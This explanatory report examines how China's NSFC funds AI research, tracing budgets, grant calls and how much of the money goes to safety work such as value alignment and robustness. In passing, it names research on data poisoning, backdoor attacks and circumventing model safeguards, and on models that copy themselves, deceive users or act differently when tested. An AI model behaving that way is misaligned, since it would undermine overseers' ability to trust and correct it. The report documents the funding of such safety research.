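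Acharya and Arnold were equally cautious about comparisons with the United States. Their total for China, including $82 million from the Major Projects, was $138 million. The US government's estimate for its 2020 fiscal year had $654 million in the AI category and another $319 million of AI work in other categories. The US figure is about five times the Chinese total, or seven times with the other categories included, but these ratios don't measure the actual difference in spending because the Chinese total is a minimum that leaves out most of the state's research budget. They thought only the NSFC's figures allowed a credible comparison with American spending. They did say that the two governments' spending was of the same order of magnitude, but they had not studied the American side in depth.

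Overestimates of China's spending have attracted more attention than underestimates. Some commentators compared annual US federal spending with a $15 billion fund that the city of Tianjin had announced for its AI industry. The money had been announced rather than spent, and it was not an annual sum, did not come from the central government, and was not mainly for R&D.

### Why acknowledgements exaggerate a funder's role

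Researchers can also try to measure the NSFC's role by counting the papers that list it as a funder. This is much easier than tracing budgets, since authors usually name their grants, but it overstates the NSFC's importance relative to the money it provides.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The dominance of big teams in China's scientific output*, studied more than 26 million papers published worldwide between 2000 and 2017, with funding data from 2008 on. Among Chinese papers supported by MOST's programs, 73.3% also credited the NSFC, while 17.5% of the NSFC's papers also credited MOST. These figures imply that about four times as many papers credited the NSFC as credited MOST.

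A paper that names both funders counts fully for each, however much each paid. A professor with a 500,000 yuan NSFC grant and a share of a 27 million yuan Major Project might well thank both in the same paper, and the two would count equally. This way of counting favors the NSFC most, because it gives out many small grants. The overlap among AI papers could be higher or lower, because the study covers all fields and the MOST programs in it predate the 2014 reform.

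Liu and colleagues dealt with the problem by excluding papers that credited both funders from their analysis of the NSFC. That suited their study of research team size, but the same method would instead understate the NSFC's part in AI, because it would drop every paper funded by both the NSFC and a larger state program.

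## Which AI research does the NSFC support, and how much of it concerns safety?

When the NSFC picks AI topics itself, it mostly funds theories of why deep learning works and AI tools for other sciences. It also explicitly funds safety research, but in small amounts. Its clearest call for safety research, in late 2024, put perhaps 9 million yuan (about $1.3 million) into the topic over two years. These calls indicate the NSFC's priorities but don't cover everything it funds, because General Program applicants choose their own topics and some of them presumably choose safety.

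### The plan for explainable AI

The best-documented program is a Major Research Plan on "explainable and generalizable next-generation AI methods". The NSFC was already issuing calls under it by 31 March 2023, the date of the NSFC's *Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2023). The plan starts from familiar complaints about deep learning, the method behind most current AI: the models are fragile, hard to explain and hungry for data. It has three scientific questions:

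- **Why does deep learning work?** The NSFC wants to know how results depend on hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training. It also wants mathematical theories of what a network can represent, how well it copes with new data, and when training converges on a solution.
- **How can AI be accurate, explainable and general without large amounts of labelled data?** The NSFC's suggested route is to combine learning with explicit rules.
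- **How can AI solve hard problems in science?** This part includes open databases and new physical models as well as algorithms.

"Explainable" has a rather mathematical meaning here. A proof that training converges helps explain why a method succeeds, but an operator can't use it to predict what a particular model will do.

The NSFC kept these three questions almost word for word in its later guides, so the plan's official aims didn't change with the rise of large models, but its topics did. CSET, which translated the 2023 and 2025 guides, named medicine, biology, physics, materials science and mathematics as prominent uses of AI in the 2023 guide. For the 2025 guide, CSET put "generative large models" first, ahead of brain-inspired and cognitive approaches.

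The NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) includes a topic on the theory of large models. It covers scaling laws (how performance improves with size), emergence (abilities that appear only in larger models) and chain of thought (working through a problem in steps). One of the biggest awards was for a new kind of general-purpose model that separates memory from reasoning. The team had to train it from scratch with at least 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads.

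The 2026 call is much smaller:

| Type of project | 2025 guide | 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivation (small, exploratory) | about 15, at 400,000 yuan for 3 years | none |
| Key support | about 6, at 3 million yuan for 4 years | about 5, at 2 million yuan for 3 years |
| Integration (large, combining several lines of work) | about 3, at 8–12 million yuan for 4 years | about 4, at 3–5 million yuan for 3 years |
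| Implied total, direct costs | 48–60 million yuan | 22–30 million yuan |

Planned funding fell by roughly half, and the small exploratory grants disappeared. After several years, the plan may simply be moving from trying out ideas to combining the ones that worked, so these changes don't necessarily mean that the NSFC has lost interest in AI.

Seven of the 11 topics in the NSFC's 2026 guide apply AI to another field. One is the design of stellarators, which are fusion reactors that hold hot plasma in twisted magnetic fields. The team working on this topic must build an open database of at least 100,000 configurations. Another is a platform for designing biological parts that survive heat, pressure, acid or alkali in industrial use. The others are scientific computing under physical constraints, imaging at extreme scales, quantum many-body physics, pathology and aerospace engines.

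The targets look very ambitious for the money. The pathology team has to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, collect data on 500,000 patients and test the results at 100 medical institutions. The engine team has to produce at least three prototypes with different levels of thrust. Each team would receive 3–5 million yuan (about $440,000–$735,000). The NSFC presumably expects the winners to bring their own computers, data and industrial partners, and it requires "a good research basis".

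The 2026 topic closest to the plan's first question is about training dynamics. Researchers must explain why scaling laws arise, where they break down, and what causes loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's error during training. They must check their findings on models with at least a billion parameters, then design a new architecture and train it on at least 30 billion tokens. That is about a thirtieth of the training text in the 2025 project on memory and reasoning, which has different aims and a larger award.

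Applicants to this plan apply through the Interdisciplinary Sciences department. They use its code, T01, and up to five codes for their own fields, so a count by main code would also miss this AI work.

### Fusion, energy and economics

On 4 March 2026, while applications for the 2026 explainable AI call were open, Rebecca Arcesati published a comment on an NSFC funding call in the *Industrial Policy and Technology* series of MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. According to a summary from the University of Marburg, *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026), many of the projects used generative AI in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing, and the individual awards were fairly modest. The date, topics and award sizes match the 2026 guide for explainable AI, so Arcesati was probably writing about the same call.

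The summary treats the call as part of a systematic, long-term effort to build AI into the sciences, and the topic list supports that. The summary also links the effort to Chinese ambitions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the guide is weaker evidence for this because it never mentions AGI. The word that CSET translates as "generalizable" shares two characters with the Chinese term for AGI, but in the plan it refers to methods that work across many tasks.

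Three more AI calls followed in September 2026. Two of them were among eight that the NSFC issued on the last day of the month, as ScienceNet's *自然科学基金委发布8个项目申请指南* (2026) reported:

- The **Shenzhen AI joint fund** opened its major program for 2026. Shenzhen shares the cost with the NSFC, and the Information Sciences department issued the call.
- A **special program for young researchers** seeks frontier work on the "deep integration" of energy science and AI. The Engineering and Materials Sciences department runs it, and the money comes from the NSFC.
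- A call on the **economics of AI** appeared at the start of the month, according to ScienceNet's *基金委发布7个项目申报指南* (2026). The NSFC pays for it through its original exploration program, which is for unusually novel ideas, and sets only the theme.

The NSFC published short notices for all three calls and put the detailed topics in its online application system, which requires a login. Outsiders can therefore see which subjects it favours, but not how large the awards are or whether the economics call, for example, covers unemployment as well as growth.

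The calls also come from several parts of the NSFC. Energy researchers and economists can now get AI funding without competing against computer scientists under the AI code, F06. This suits a policy of spreading AI through the sciences.

### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, which complicates the search for safety research in these calls. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety, distinguishes the two in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It uses "safety" for research to prevent AI systems from causing broad harm through accidents or misuse, and "security" for research to protect the systems themselves from attack.

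*Anquan* also covers content security, which in China includes political control. Companies must register public chatbots with the government, and the required safety and security test covers content that violates "core socialist values", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). An *anquan* grant could therefore fund a censorship filter, a defence against hackers, better protection of private data, or research on alignment, which tries to make models act as people intend.

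NYU Shanghai's summary of the late-2024 call, *2024 NSFC Special Program “Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence”* (2024), translates the same Chinese phrase as "governance and safety" in its introduction and "Governance and Security" in its list of funding areas. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, said in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that policy documents can leave the meaning unclear. But he thought security work could also provide a basis for handling the risks of more advanced systems.

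Western observers disagree about how much this matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found growing evidence that China shares foreign concerns about extreme risks and sees AI safety as worth "significant technical investment". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that key parts of the state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". These views are compatible, because the state can worry about losing control of AI and also want AI that protects the Party.

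"Value alignment" raises the same difficulty, because the phrase doesn't specify whose values a model should follow. Concordia describes FLAMES, a benchmark from the Shanghai AI Lab that tests models for both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. Training a model to refuse to help with a chemical weapon may involve much the same method as training it to avoid a political subject.

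### Calls that name safety

In January 2024, Sixth Tone reported that Concordia judged China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, through either NSFC grants or government plans. It added that a grant program for generative AI safety and evaluation, announced in December 2023, might signal a change.

That program was probably the first of three calls that Concordia listed in May 2024. That call offered 3 million yuan in total, and two of its six research directions were on safety, one on aligning large models with values and safety requirements and the other on automated evaluation. Concordia described the projects as the NSFC's first on value alignment. The second call was worth 20 million yuan, and one of its 11 directions covered problems such as data poisoning and backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model's training so that it later misbehaves. The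 third was a joint fund with the telecoms company China Unicom. One of its 19 directions was on speech-synthesis models and included value alignment and bias.

If every direction in a call received the same amount, the first call provided about 1 million yuan for safety and the second about 1.8 million. By then Concordia was more positive, writing that AI safety had begun to receive more attention in national science funding.

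The special program of late 2024, "Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence", was larger. The NSFC planned to spend 35 million yuan in direct costs on 10–15 projects, an average of 2–3 million each. Applicants needed a senior professional title and had ten days in December to apply. They had to show how they would test their work on Chinese hardware and software and release it as open source.

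The program had 12 topics. Four were about data and five about generative AI, including smaller models and models that recognise emotions. The last three came under "AI governance and safety":

- **Trustworthy interaction between people and AI.** Researchers were to study the safety and privacy risks of AI agents, from how a single agent perceives and plans to how several agents work together, and to build a framework for evaluating them.
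- **Models that are safe and controllable from within.** This included tracing a model's weaknesses to its neurons and detecting and correcting abnormal behaviour. It also included watermarks and "fingerprints" for models, to protect their owners' copyright.
- **Identifying AI-generated content and aligning models with values and ethics.** This topic covered the principles of safety alignment, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and fairness.

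Much of this is safety research by any definition. The work on agents and abnormal behaviour fits Concordia's narrower definition well, and the third topic explicitly includes alignment. But the watermarking in the second topic would mainly help a company prove that somebody had copied its model.

If the money were split equally among the 12 topics, the three safety topics would receive a quarter of it, or 8.75 million yuan, and the one that includes alignment would receive about 2.9 million yuan ($430,000). But the NSFC did not promise an equal split, and applicants did not have to cover everything in a topic. It is unclear who won the grants, or whether every safety topic got one. The projects are due to finish on 31 December 2026.

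These sums are far below what some senior Chinese scientists have asked for. In November 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, called for 10% of AI capital to go to safety. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and the policy scholar Xue Lan signed an international call for a third of AI research funding to go to safety, according to Sixth Tone. The special program met Zhang's 10% target within its own budget, but it is a small part of the NSFC's AI spending. In 2018 the NSFC was giving AI research $118 million a year, according to Acharya and Arnold's keyword search. The special program's safety topics will receive about $1.3 million over two years, which is about 1% of that 2018 total.

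The program also has no obvious successor. The explainable AI guides for 2025 and 2026 contain no topic devoted to safety. None of the AI calls from September 2026 has "safety" in its title, although their detailed topics may include it.

### Safety research without the label

Concordia's earlier judgement still seems right about the money that the NSFC sets aside for safety. It is a less reliable guide to how much safety research the NSFC supports, because researchers can also work on safety with grants awarded for other topics.

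Concordia AI counted about seven papers a month from Chinese institutions on the safety of frontier AI in 2023, and 18 a month in 2024. It defines frontier AI as the most capable general models, along with narrower systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Its count reached 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). These figures measure research output rather than funding, so they neither confirm nor refute what Concordia said about state investment. EconoTimes also pointed to a lack of figures on targeted funding. Concordia's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced a new edition of the *State of AI Safety in China* report on 14 July 2026.

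Safety research output grew roughly eightfold in about three years without a large, visible safety program at the NSFC. Concordia counted five private laboratories among the active groups at the end of 2024, so companies paid for some of the work. Most of the groups are in universities, where salaries, students' stipends and ordinary research grants can all support safety research.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a two-week visit in July 2026, reports that China has no equivalent of the American non-profits that pursue unusual safety ideas with a rich donor's money, which is another reason to take ordinary grants seriously. China's safety researchers are mostly professors on normal academic career tracks, for whom the NSFC is an obvious place to apply. Many of their projects, such as finding ways around a model's safeguards, don't require training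 a large model, so an average Information Sciences grant of 500,000 yuan could pay for a useful study of that kind.

The evidence that the NSFC supports safety research is strongest for robustness. Concordia includes resistance to attack in its definition of safety research, and reported that the NSFC had issued calls similar to the 20 million yuan one in both 2022 and 2023. The NSFC was therefore funding robustness research before its first call on value alignment. Concordia's count of papers leaves out most research on smaller models, so it probably misses some of the robustness work that the NSFC supports.

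The case for counting explainability research as safety research is weaker. Some topics in the 2025 guide could help safety researchers, especially those on how chain of thought works and on detecting inputs unlike the training data. In 2026 the nearest topic is a "world model" for robots, which predicts how their physical surroundings will change. The team must study uncertainty and safe decisions, and keep violations of physical constraints, such as those on energy and collisions, to 5% or less. Safety here means physical safety, such as avoiding collisions. The word for alignment (对齐) appears in the guide only under pathology, where it means matching different kinds of medical data.

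Researchers don't always find ordinary funding adequate for safety work. Fu Jie, who was studying how to interpret advanced models at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Sixth Tone in January 2024 that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't get enough money for it. He mentioned industry funding in particular, and Hong Kong has its own research council, so his experience is only indirect evidence about the NSFC. He also worried that safety work might not help a researcher's career. Even a small NSFC grant with "safety" in its title could help with that, because Chinese universities value NSFC grants as marks of status.

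The best test would be to check who funded Chinese AI safety papers. The Cognitive Revolution lists recent Chinese work on models that copy themselves, deceive users or behave differently when they detect a test, and most such papers should name their grants. Concordia's published method for 2024 sorts papers by research direction and senior author, but not by funder. A researcher could add the funders from the acknowledgements and separate General Program grants from special programs and joint funds. This would show how often the NSFC funds safety research, but not how much money it contributes.
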